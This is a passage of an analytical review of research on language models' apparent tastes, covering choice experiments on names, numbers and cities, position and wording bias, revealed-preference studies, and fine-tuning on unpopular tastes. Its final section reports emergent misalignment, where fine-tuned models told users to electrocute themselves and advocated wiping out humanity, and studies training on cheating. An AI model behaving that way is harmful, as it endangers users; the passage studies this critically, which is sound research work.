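| Name with an opening vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Name with more "bouba" letters | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Number shown first | 59% | 50% | 63% | 48% | 57% |
| Name shown first | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |
| City shown first | 51% | 47% | 51% | 39% | not tested |

"Bouba" letters are those with a soft sound. The label comes from experiments in which people tend to match the made-up word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. The models also leaned towards cities with soft-sounding names (57% to 61%) and towards those with shorter names.

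The preferences for larger numbers and for names that were popular in 2020 are well outside the range that random rankings produce. The preference for primes is less certain, because the rates for the two Gemini models and Haiku fall within the range for chance. Every model also saw the same pairs, so their agreement isn't five separate confirmations. The highest rate for names, 97%, is Gemini 3 Flash's preference for names with more rare letters, but only about a dozen pairs differed in that feature.

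Features also overlap, so a name that starts with a vowel may win because such names are in fashion. Blumer and colleagues therefore constructed minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and match as closely as possible in the others. In these pairs, names that were popular in 2020 won 75% to 86% of the time, a larger effect than in the main results.

The minimal pairs leave it unsettled whether there is a strong preference for multiples of ten. They showed an increase of 31 to 35 points, or a win rate above 80%, but in the main results multiples of ten won only 37% to 52% of the time. Blumer and colleagues list this feature among the preferences that stay strong whichever method they use, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

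One possible explanation is that no perfect minimal pair exists for this feature. Any number divisible by both 2 and 5 is a multiple of ten, so 370 can't be paired with a number that matches it on both counts but isn't a multiple of ten. The experimenters would have to pair it with something like 375 or 372. A model might choose 370 over either of those and still choose 373, a prime, over 370. The high rate in the minimal pairs and the low rate in the main results could then both be right, though one of them may be a mistake.

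The results don't look like typicality bias alone. Small and round numbers are probably more common in text than large primes, so a model that favoured familiar numbers should have preferred the small and round ones. With names, a higher frequency in the whole US population made almost no difference (45% to 52%), and neither did popularity among babies born in 1980 (44% to 54%). The choices depended instead on whether a name was recently fashionable. Another language model summarised the reasoning that a model had written before choosing between names, and it often listed modernity among the reasons. That matches the choices, although these explanations came from an older set of names.

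The preference for larger numbers is weaker evidence of taste than the preferences among names and cities. One of the 50 wordings asks which number has "a greater intrinsic value". A larger number literally has a greater value, so a model that picks 812 over 97 may be answering the question literally. Names and cities don't have this problem.

### Position

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time. Suppose it picks the first name because of position alone in a fraction f of comparisons and chooses by the names themselves in the rest. Since every pair appears in both orders, the choices based on names split evenly between first and second place, so f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.82, and position alone would decide 64% of comparisons.

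This also limits how strong any other preference can appear. In the 64% of comparisons that position settles, each name wins half the time. Even if Haiku chose the more fashionable name in all of the other 36%, that name would win only 32% + 36% = 68% of the time. It actually won 65% of the time. Haiku may therefore favor fashionable names as consistently as the other models do when position doesn't settle the choice.

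A model's position bias seems to vary with what it is choosing between. Haiku picked the first city only 51% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini, which was neutral about the order of names, picked the second city 61% of the time. Blumer and colleagues write that all the models favoured the first name, but for three of the five the rate was 51% or 52%.

Random sampling explains little of this. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash still picked the larger number 70% of the time, and Haiku still picked the first name 82% of the time. If Gemini had a 70% chance of picking the larger number in every comparison, it should have picked the larger number almost every time at the lower temperature. This suggests that Gemini reliably picks the larger number in some pairs and wordings and the smaller one in others.

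### Wording

To produce the 50 wordings, the researchers had a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" in five rounds of ten. They tested whether the variation between wordings was larger than would be expected by chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was larger for every feature they examined.

In Blumer and colleagues' table, the variation exceeds chance at p < 0.001 for nine of the fourteen combinations of model and domain, although their summary reports this for nearly all of them. Three more combinations showed a weaker effect, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant effect for numbers (p = 0.62) or names (p = 0.08). Wording accounted for between 1% and 20% of the variation in choices, with the highest share for Haiku's choices between numbers.

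Even so, wording could reverse a preference. The "put first" question made Gemini 2.5 Flash choose names alphabetically and pick the number that comes first on the number line, instead of leaning towards larger numbers as it usually did. The researchers found no obvious cause for most of the other differences between wordings.

Wording affected the influence of position in some regular ways. Commands, such as "Please identify your preferred option", pushed models towards the first option. Wordings with an inserted phrase, such as "Which name, when weighed against the other, would you ultimately favor?", may have pushed them towards the second, at least for words. Models leaned more strongly towards options that came first, on the page or in sorted order, when a question was worded as a decision or judgement than when it asked what appealed to them. A wording that favoured the first name usually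 favoured the first city as well.

A result from one wording can therefore mislead anyone trying to measure taste. Averaging over many wordings helps only if most of them are about preference, because fifty paraphrases of "Which would you put first?" would give a precise measurement of alphabetical order instead.

### How consistent the choices were

The smallest set of choices that an experimenter would have to reverse to get one consistent ranking is called the feedback arc set.

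Suppose a model picks Silverglade over Veridian Bay, Veridian Bay over Azure Peak, and Azure Peak over Silverglade. No ranking fits all three choices, but reversing any one of them would make them consistent, so the feedback arc set contains one choice out of three, or 33%. For a model that chooses at random within each pair, the share approaches 50% as the number of items grows.

Blumer and colleagues computed the feedback arc set from an older set of comparisons that covered every possible pair in both orders. They first combined the wordings by majority vote, separately for each order. The feedback arc set contained 7% of the comparisons for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. The model was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the graph these figures come from isn't labelled with a model name. The names came from a language model instead of the census, so the 7% is for different names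 than the win rates above.

These percentages include position bias as well as cycles. Suppose a model picks Silverglade over Veridian Bay in both orders, and Veridian Bay over Azure Peak in both orders, but picks whichever comes first when choosing between Silverglade and Azure Peak. Its preferences among the three cities don't form a cycle, but any ranking contradicts at least one of its six choices, so the feedback arc set contains one in six, or 17%. Similarly, the 7% for names could arise with no real cycles if the model's answer changed with the order in 14% of pairs. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on how often the model's preferences form cycles, and cycles seem to become rarer as models become more capable.

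Single wordings varied much more than the majority. For names, all but one wording gave between 10% and 28%. One of the two least consistent wordings was the command "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", which fits the finding that commands favour the first option. For numbers, the range was from 0.2% to a third.

The wording with 0.2% was "Regarding these two numbers, which one would you put first?" The answers are almost perfectly consistent because putting numbers in order is sorting, which can't produce a cycle. The wording with a third was "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?", which is much closer to a question about taste. High consistency is therefore weak evidence of an aesthetic preference, since any fixed rule produces it, including one unrelated to taste. An experimenter also has to find out what the rule is.

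### When the model writes the list as well

People often ask a model for a list of ideas and then ask it to pick the best one. Blumer and colleagues found that the way Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its list of cities was related to its later choices.

The list consists mostly of runs of names that share a theme. Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell appear together because the model was going through the seasons. Other runs cover chess and medieval trades, and the last 18 names come from the game *The Sims 4*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro sorted the list into 19 such themes. When the researchers shuffled the cities and had a model sort them again, it produced broadly similar groups, so the themes don't depend on the order of the list.

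When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between cities, it favoured ancient cities, mythical places and those from *The Sims 4* under almost every wording. It disfavoured cities themed on medieval trades and chess. These differences were larger than when the researchers assigned cities to themes at random.

Blumer and colleagues argue that features fixed in advance, such as length or vowels, can't express this kind of preference, because the themes exist only once the model has written its list. But the themes also differ in those features. All 18 names in the medieval group are possessives such as "Shipwright's Harbor" and "Wainwright's Wheel", and none starts with a vowel. The eight mythical places include Olympus, Asgard, Elysium, Avalon and Atlantis, and six of them start with a vowel. A model that preferred short names with opening vowels would choose the mythical places without responding to their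 theme. The researchers could test for this by comparing short trade names with long mythical ones.

Familiarity is another possible explanation. The ancient cities include Rome, Athens and Constantinople, which are real, while the model probably invented "Chandler's Wick". Typicality bias could play a part here, though it doesn't explain the choices among numbers.

The themes make it harder to tell whether a model prefers its earlier ideas. According to one passage of the paper, cities earlier in the list tend to win, but in the results they won only 42% to 49% of the time. The ancient, mythical and *Sims* names all come late in the list, which would give later names an advantage even if order had no effect on the model's choices. Within a theme, the earlier names did slightly better.

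Whatever its cause, a model's tendency to list certain kinds of options can affect its final choice. If it fills 18 of 200 places with trade names it will hardly ever choose, it has fewer serious candidates. The person asking sees only the winner and might assume it is the best of 200 ideas. Newer models may do something similar more openly, since some divide a list of 50 into five themed groups of ten without being asked.

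All five models in the study were among their developers' smaller and cheaper ones. Larger models might be less sensitive to position or wording. The study also covered only short items, where a feature such as an opening vowel is easy to isolate. It's unclear how such leanings would combine in a whole poem or story.

### Whether models agree about songs and videos

The five language models came from four developers but mostly leaned the same way. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of agreement directly in *Understanding Machine Taste*, using Korean pop music. They asked models to choose between two songs, or two silent music videos, by the same girl group, drawing on 373 songs and 278 videos from 14 groups. Each model judged every pair five times in each order, and the researchers used its choices to rank the songs or videos within each group.

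They measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For songs, W ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 across the 14 groups. For videos, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.77. These figures aren't directly comparable, because W depends on the number of rankings. If m models rank at random, W averages 1/m. The study had only 6 versions of audio models but 28 of video models, so chance alone gives about 0.17 for songs and 0.04 for videos. The average correlation between two models' rankings is easier to compare, and follows from W by the formula

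average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and 0.45 to 0.76 for videos. The averages over the 14 groups are about 0.16 and 0.57. The gap between the models' agreement about videos and their agreement about songs is therefore even larger than it is in the published values of W.

The rankings of songs and of their videos were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. For example, TWICE's "YES or YES" came first among the group's songs but twentieth among its videos. This needn't mean that the models' taste is unstable, because different models judged the songs and the videos, and a good song can have a dull video.

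Agreement about videos may also reflect the models' ability to recognise skill rather than their taste. The instructions told each model to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan, and to look at choreography, camera work, styling, editing and production value. Unlike two numbers, two videos can differ in how well their makers did these things, and models that can recognise skilled camera work should agree about it. Wang and colleagues also compared the models' combined video ranking with early YouTube views for three groups. The correlations were 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, but only aespa's remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Expensive videos may both look better and get more promotion, which would produce a correlation even if viewers and models had different tastes.

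### What agreement can and can't show

As with the reward models built on Llama and Gemma, a preference that recurs across several developers' models probably isn't an accident of one training run. So the agreement Blumer and colleagues found is evidence that these preferences aren't noise, though it is much weaker evidence about where they came from.

Models can agree because they learned from the same material. Most developers train on large amounts of public web text, which would include the same discussions of fashionable baby names. Some also use the same image collections. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists LAION-2B, COYO and the video collection WebVid among the public sources for one of the models in the K-pop study. If the captions and comments in such data praise certain kinds of picture, several models could learn the same preference without influencing one another.

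Some of the models in the K-pop study are also more closely related. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.5* is built on Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B, according to its model card. Alibaba also made two of the other four video families. Together these account for half of the 28 versions tested. The experiments on reward models showed that models with the same base tend to share preferences even after further training, so it would be a mistake to treat the 28 versions as independent evidence.

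The two audio model families in the K-pop study, MOSS-Audio and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, are connected through their training data. The OpenMOSS team's *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) describes using Qwen3-Omni to transcribe speech and describe general sounds, and names it as one of the models that could supply the first descriptions of music. The highest agreement between any two audio models in the study, a correlation of 0.53, was between the reasoning version of the larger MOSS model and the standard version of Qwen3-Omni. Shared descriptions of music could explain that correlation even if the models did not independently agree about which songs are good.

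A shared origin doesn't guarantee agreement. The correlation between the standard and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Omni was −0.09. The reasoning version agreed with none of the MOSS models, although OpenMOSS had used it to write descriptions of general audio. Either different training changed the preferences of the two Qwen versions, or at least one of them was choosing largely at random.

The correlations between models can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose that two models have exactly the same taste, but each has such trouble hearing differences between songs that its rankings from two repeated tests correlate at only 0.3. The two models' rankings would then also correlate at about 0.3, which could look like a difference in taste. Two models with perfectly stable but unrelated tastes would show no correlation. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to report how well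 each model reproduces its own ranking. They repeated every comparison five times, so they may already have the data to calculate this.

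## What twenty models choose to do and to write

A trial that asks a model to choose between the cities Silverglade and Veridian Bay ends when the model names one. Researchers can also have a model carry out the option it picked, or give it no options and see what it produces. Some have concluded from such experiments that language models have preferences nobody trained them to have. Others have found that the preferences models express make little difference to the quality of their work.

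### A utility function fitted to stated choices

A well-known version of the first claim rests on stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question in both orders to measure how often a model chose one outcome over the other.

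They then fitted a utility function, which summarises a set of choices by giving every outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. Their version gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², which is larger when choices involving that outcome are less predictable:

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the parrot's mean utility is 1 higher than a kayak's. The model should choose the parrot 76% of the time if both variances are 1, but only 59% of the time if both are 9.

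A function like this predicts choices well only if the choices come close to following a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that its predictions became more accurate as models got larger. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

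Some of this coherence may come from the outcomes being compared. Most people would rank a 10% fall in global poverty above a new kayak, and a larger model could rank them that way every time because it knows more about what people value. People share no such ranking of Silverglade and Veridian Bay. Averaging over both orders also makes a model that always picks the first option look indifferent between all the outcomes, so larger models may seem more decisive partly because their position bias is weaker.

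In one test that comes close to aesthetics, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each answer was also the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models' answers matched more than 60% of the time. This shows that the two ways of asking tend to give the same answer, but not that the answer reflects taste, because a model that always named the most famous or most valuable painting would also pass.

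### Making models carry out their choices

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Each model named its chosen task on the first line of its answer and then had to do it. Anthropic had already reported revealed preferences for some Claude models in system cards, the technical documents it publishes with them. According to Wang and colleagues, those reports covered harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency, none of which concerns style.

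Economists like experiments with real consequences because they give people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who says they would enjoy sorting a long list then has to sort it. It's less clear that this works for models, since a model that doesn't mind which task it does has no reason to avoid naming either one. Wang and colleagues don't include a comparison with models that only state a choice, so it's hard to tell whether having to do the work changed any answers.

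One experiment had models choose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, such as alphabetizing 40 words or 80. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, alphabetizing words and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA. For each task, the researchers fitted a curve showing how often a model picked the shorter version as the amount of text required increased, so that they could compare tedious and creative tasks of the same length.

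Models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it wasn't, and this gap tended to be wider in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among nine that don't, which could be chance (p = 0.10). The more capable reasoning models also chose the longer creative task more often, so they weren't simply avoiding work.

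But the tedious tasks have right and wrong answers, while the creative ones mostly don't, and the instructions told the models not to show any working. If a model converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right, but only a 20% chance with a list of 160. Training that rewards correct answers would then favour the shorter list, even if the model had no dislike of tedium. However, the gap widens with capability, which counts against this explanation, because more capable models make fewer mistakes and we might expect the gap to narrow. Testing the models on something dull but nearly impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a list of words, would help show whether they are avoiding tedium or mistakes.

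### Questions modelled on free writing

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They added 20 "leisure" questions based on what models write when they can write anything. For each of these, they gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a piece of free writing and asked it for a casual question that might have prompted it. For example, it turned a piece about the hidden complexity of fungi into a chatty, all-lower-case question about what makes fungi special and why scientists are only now finding it out.

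Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points, which means the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

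A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, so the two sets differ in more than subject. Wang and colleagues tried to hide this by asking for varied grammar and capitalisation, but the wording may still be more familiar to other models. The fungi question could also be read as a request to explain a concept, the most popular category of real question. A fair comparison would use the same process to turn essays on assigned subjects, such as mortgages or shoe sizes, into questions. If models also preferred those questions to real ones, the way the questions were written would explain at least part of the result.

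Because all 20 models saw the same 20 leisure questions, the experiment shows that models like questions resembling what models in general write, but it doesn't show that each model prefers its own subjects. A stronger test would check whether GPT 5.4 favours questions drawn from its own essays over those from Gemini's.

Even so, the subjects these models wrote about when left alone were also the ones they chose when they had alternatives, which wasn't the case for GPT-5.5 and goblins.

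Wang and colleagues also had the models label questions for features such as tone and writing quality, then estimated how each feature affected the choices. Models preferred well-written questions and avoided those that were obscene or where an honest answer would be unwelcome. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

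### What models write when they can write anything

For the free writing, each model received the same prompt 20 times. The prompt invited it to write about anything, with "complete freedom" over subject, form and style. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 results (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19) and "lyrical" (17). Few pieces were informational or instructive, though users mostly ask for these kinds of writing.

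Llama 3.3 70B was among the least capable of the 20 models in the study. A single label covers 84% of the pieces, which could mean that they sound alike or that the labeller uses the word for anything reflective. Labels from a second model or a few human readers could settle this.

The subjects varied much more than the tone. Memory was the most common, with 38 pieces, followed by attention with 28. The researchers had merged similar themes until the list stopped changing or was down to 25. An even spread over 25 themes would give each one 16 pieces, so memory appeared a little over twice as often as it would in an even spread. Silence, stillness and imperfection were also common, which suggests a shared mood. The mix of essays, fiction and poems varied from model to model.

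Earlier work had found similar agreement on a much narrower request. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and used another model to label each comparison. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The original researchers also shared answers from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and the weaver in only 3.3%.

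One image dominated, but the answers also included many rare ones, so a different prompt can bring out more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

Schaeffer and colleagues' other main objection concerns what counts as similar. Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. For comparison, they used answers to unrelated prompts, which hardly resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence remains after this correction.

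Neither study collected human answers, and many people would also compare time to a river. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare language models with people, and it found the models' answers much more alike than people's. Mode collapse could explain why one model keeps comparing time to a river, and similar pretraining text could explain why several models do.

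The models' choices differed more when they had tools. Wang and colleagues gave each model 20 sessions of "free time", each capped at ten turns, with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew fractals and simulated Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and stopped early, so differences in ability explain part of the divergence.

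The contrast with the essays is also somewhat indirect, because the 84% describes tone, whereas the researchers sorted the tool sessions by kind of activity and used a different model to label them. Models that share a leaning towards quiet, abstract subjects could write similar prose but use a command line quite differently. The contemplative tone may also be a response to this particular prompt, if models expect an AI to write that way when asked what it would like to say.

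### Coherence and capability

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in the choices of more capable models. On the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67 across the 20 models. It was also negative with each of the six other measures of capability they tried.

Some of the models had a very strong position bias, which complicates this. Between two equally attractive work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first about 257 times for every time it picked the second. Each model saw each pair only once, in random order, so a model that always chose by position would seem to choose at random, and about a quarter of its triplets would be cycles. If weaker models have stronger position biases, cycles will become less common as capability rises, even if the models' rankings of the questions are equally consistent.

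Wang and colleagues checked this by leaving out models with strong position biases. Among the remaining 14, the ordinary correlation on questions was −0.60 (p = 0.02), but the rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, was −0.43 (p = 0.13). They repeated the check in a third experiment, where models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. Among the 13 models left, the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42).

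The trend could be real despite these weaker figures. With 14 models, a rank correlation of −0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to slightly above zero. Some improvement with capability still seems likely for the questions. For the work tasks, the data are consistent with either a real trend or none.

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or inconsistent values. That is reasonable for deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but it doesn't help determine whether the model has tastes, because a model that picks the first option regardless of content hasn't ranked the options.

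The paper calls the preferences "stable", but it tested only some kinds of stability. The preferences held across many questions of the same type and across models. Each experiment used a single wording, and Blumer and colleagues found that a new wording can reverse a model's choice. No model received the same pair of questions twice.

### Whether the preferences are emergent

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers earn money when models do tedious work, so they have no reason to train models to avoid it. They train models heavily on code, yet the models prefer answering a question about fungi to fixing a computer. Nothing obvious in training would make a model dislike real estate tasks, which came last among the nine sectors in the work experiment.

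This argument is stronger against the idea that developers intended these preferences than against the idea that training objectives produced them. The goblin habit would have met this definition of emergent until OpenAI found a reward that favoured it. Outsiders can't see the rewards used to train most of the 20 models, so their failure to think of an explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

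Real estate's low score may be a side effect of a preference for technical work. Elo scores are relative, so if training on code and mathematics raises that preference, the scores of other sectors must fall. The only remaining question would be why real estate fell further than manufacturing or health care, which ended up near the middle.

Alternatively, the models may have picked up these preferences in pretraining. People often complain about tedious work and seldom about inventing metaphors, and a model that has learned to predict their writing may choose accordingly. The preferences would then still come from a learned objective, predicting text. A pretraining origin would also help explain why models agree. The typical rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for sectors of work. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike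 as the models got larger, and suggested overlapping pretraining data as the cause.

Comparing each model with its pretrained version would show which preferences existed before reward training. Wang and colleagues write that they couldn't do this without access to the pretrained versions. Those of the closed models are unavailable, but Meta and DeepSeek have published the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3, both of which were in the study. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, but an experimenter could still measure the probability they assign to each option, as Christian and colleagues did when they traced reward models' leanings to pretraining.

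Wang and colleagues accept the objection that a preference may really be for something that goes along with one of their labels, and note that studies of people have the same problem. They also discuss whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. They answer that the models have to do the work they choose, and that most of the choices have no obvious right answer. The second point is stronger for a choice between two Quora questions than for an invitation to write freely, where a model could easily guess what kind of answer would interest a researcher.

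### Whether preferences predict behaviour

A model could make consistent choices in all these experiments and still behave as if it had no such preferences elsewhere. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared what models say they value with how they decide. They gave four models medical cases and asked each model for the probability that the patient was ill. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, they estimated how heavily each model weighed each kind of error.

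Suppose a model acts as if the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If it puts the chance of illness at 30%, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing illness and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing illness is only 0.4, so it should diagnose.

The best-fitting costs for each model accounted for 61% to 82% of its decisions. Yamin and colleagues call this substantial but imperfect consistency, while Wang and colleagues describe it as only moderate. The higher figures may overstate the models' consistency, because some models deferred almost every time in some settings, and a low cost of deferring fits any model that always defers. The costs that the models said they would use matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. A model's description of its own taste could be just as unreliable.

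Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as different numbers of people or animals saved, or different policies enacted. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the rest, so the preferences were coherent. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a web forum post about the experiment, describes the rankings as mostly sensible (the models valued elephants' lives above cockroaches', for example) and broadly similar across models.

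The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt presented the work as an entry in a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes tied to them. The table shows how often the panel preferred the entry from the first prompt in each comparison, excluding ties.

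| Difference between the two prompts | First entry preferred |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Offering a preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the models to try hard improved the work in 25. So the models could write better, and the panel could tell when they did. Larger gaps in preference didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Zhou and Ackerman also chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid promoting. The work got worse for these, which suggests that the models didn't ignore the stakes altogether.

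Other results are mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their final moves in games, when they have no later moves to plan for. Its predictions of how much money a model would take for itself were consistently inaccurate.

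The experiments with incentives are a harsh test for an aesthetic preference, which should show in the style of the work. A writer who likes short sentences writes them, but nobody would expect that writer to translate better if promised more short sentences in the world. The free essays in Wang and colleagues' study come closer to testing for such a preference, since the models chose the tone themselves and later preferred questions that invited similar pieces. But those essays had no assigned subject, so they don't show whether a model that writes contemplatively when free to choose its subject would also do so in a story about a bank robbery.

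## Fine-tuning a model on unpopular tastes

None of the preference measurements so far changed the model between questions. Further training could erase a taste, or change it as a side effect of changing something else. Researchers have tested both possibilities by fine-tuning models to like things that most people dislike.

### Harmless answers with harmful side effects

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly in areas the training didn't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first known case. After researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, the model told some users to electrocute themselves and advocated wiping out humanity. Later studies got similar results with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating on tasks. In all of these studies the training data was harmful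 or dishonest, so the model could have been generalising from one kind of bad behaviour to others.

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a research note by Woodruff on a web forum, describes fine-tuning a model on data with nothing harmful in it. In each example, a user asks about taste in visual art, music, colours, architecture or atmosphere, and the model states an unpopular preference. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, uses the same kind of data and prints three examples, including one in which the model has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos and another in which it admires Soviet-era housing blocks.

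After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. Woodruff also found the effect in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A control dataset of popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused much less misalignment. Longer answers that explained the preference, or stated it mildly, didn't remove the effect. Woodruff concludes from these results that the unpopularity of the tastes causes the misalignment.

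The 15.9% is hard to compare with figures from other studies. The usual test has only eight open questions, so a model that answered one of them badly every time and the rest well would score 12.5%. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) rescored identical answers under different judges and thresholds, and the rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons within a study, such as between models trained on unpopular and popular tastes, are safer.

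Gupta and colleagues also independently replicated the effect. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the unpopular tastes, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A forum post is therefore no longer the only evidence for the basic effect, although the estimate of its size in GPT-4.1 still comes from Woodruff and collaborators.

### Unpopular, unusual or uncooperative

The control dataset rules out that simply expressing any taste causes the misalignment. It doesn't isolate unpopularity as the cause, because the popular answers are also closer to what the model would have said anyway. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any sufficiently strange training data may weaken a model's safety training. As support, they replicated another forum experiment, which used harmless but scatological training data, and found a misalignment rate of 4.52%, not far below the rate for tastes.

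Separating the two explanations would require tastes that are just as surprising but not disliked. One commenter on Woodruff's post proposed a version of this test set on a doom metal forum, where praise for funeral doom is ordinary but praise for Taylor Swift is provocative. If training on the funeral doom praise left the model well behaved and training on the Taylor Swift praise didn't, provocation would matter more than unpopularity.

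The dataset may also contain tastes that are typical of misaligned models as well as unpopular, because Woodruff started from preferences that such models had expressed and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to generate more. Some answers are slightly uncooperative, too. In the third example that Tan and colleagues print, the user asks whether the model prefers warm or cool colours, and it picks metallic ones. The reply is harmless, but training on it teaches the model to ignore the options it was given. If many examples do this and the control examples don't, the model learned this habit as well as the tastes.

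### The effect in the other direction

Woodruff had the idea for the dataset after seeing the reverse effect. Models trained on medical disinformation, lies or cheating tended to prefer art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike. They were also much more willing than ordinary models to say what they liked.

The misaligned model's greater willingness to name a favourite complicates the comparison. Suppose that an ordinary model declines to name one in 80% of conversations, while a misaligned model declines in 10%. The misaligned model would give more unpopular answers even if their tastes were the same. Giving both models a forced choice would remove this difference. The finding also has the weakest support of those discussed here, since it comes only from the forum note.

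Models trained on medical disinformation, which contains nothing about music, expressed different tastes in music. If this result holds up, the models' original tastes were not stable enough to survive training on unrelated material.

### Keeping the taste without the misbehaviour

Tan and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call inoculation prompting. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, left the questions and answers unchanged, and removed the instruction before testing. The model became misaligned far less often than one trained on the same examples without the instruction, but it kept its unpopular tastes.

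They measured taste with eight forced choices, each put to the model in four wordings and with the order of the options randomised.

| Subject | Popular option | Unpopular option |
|---|---|---|
| Film | *The Godfather* | *Sharknado* |
| Writer | Ernest Hemingway | Stephenie Meyer |
| Song | "Hey Ya" | "Friday" |
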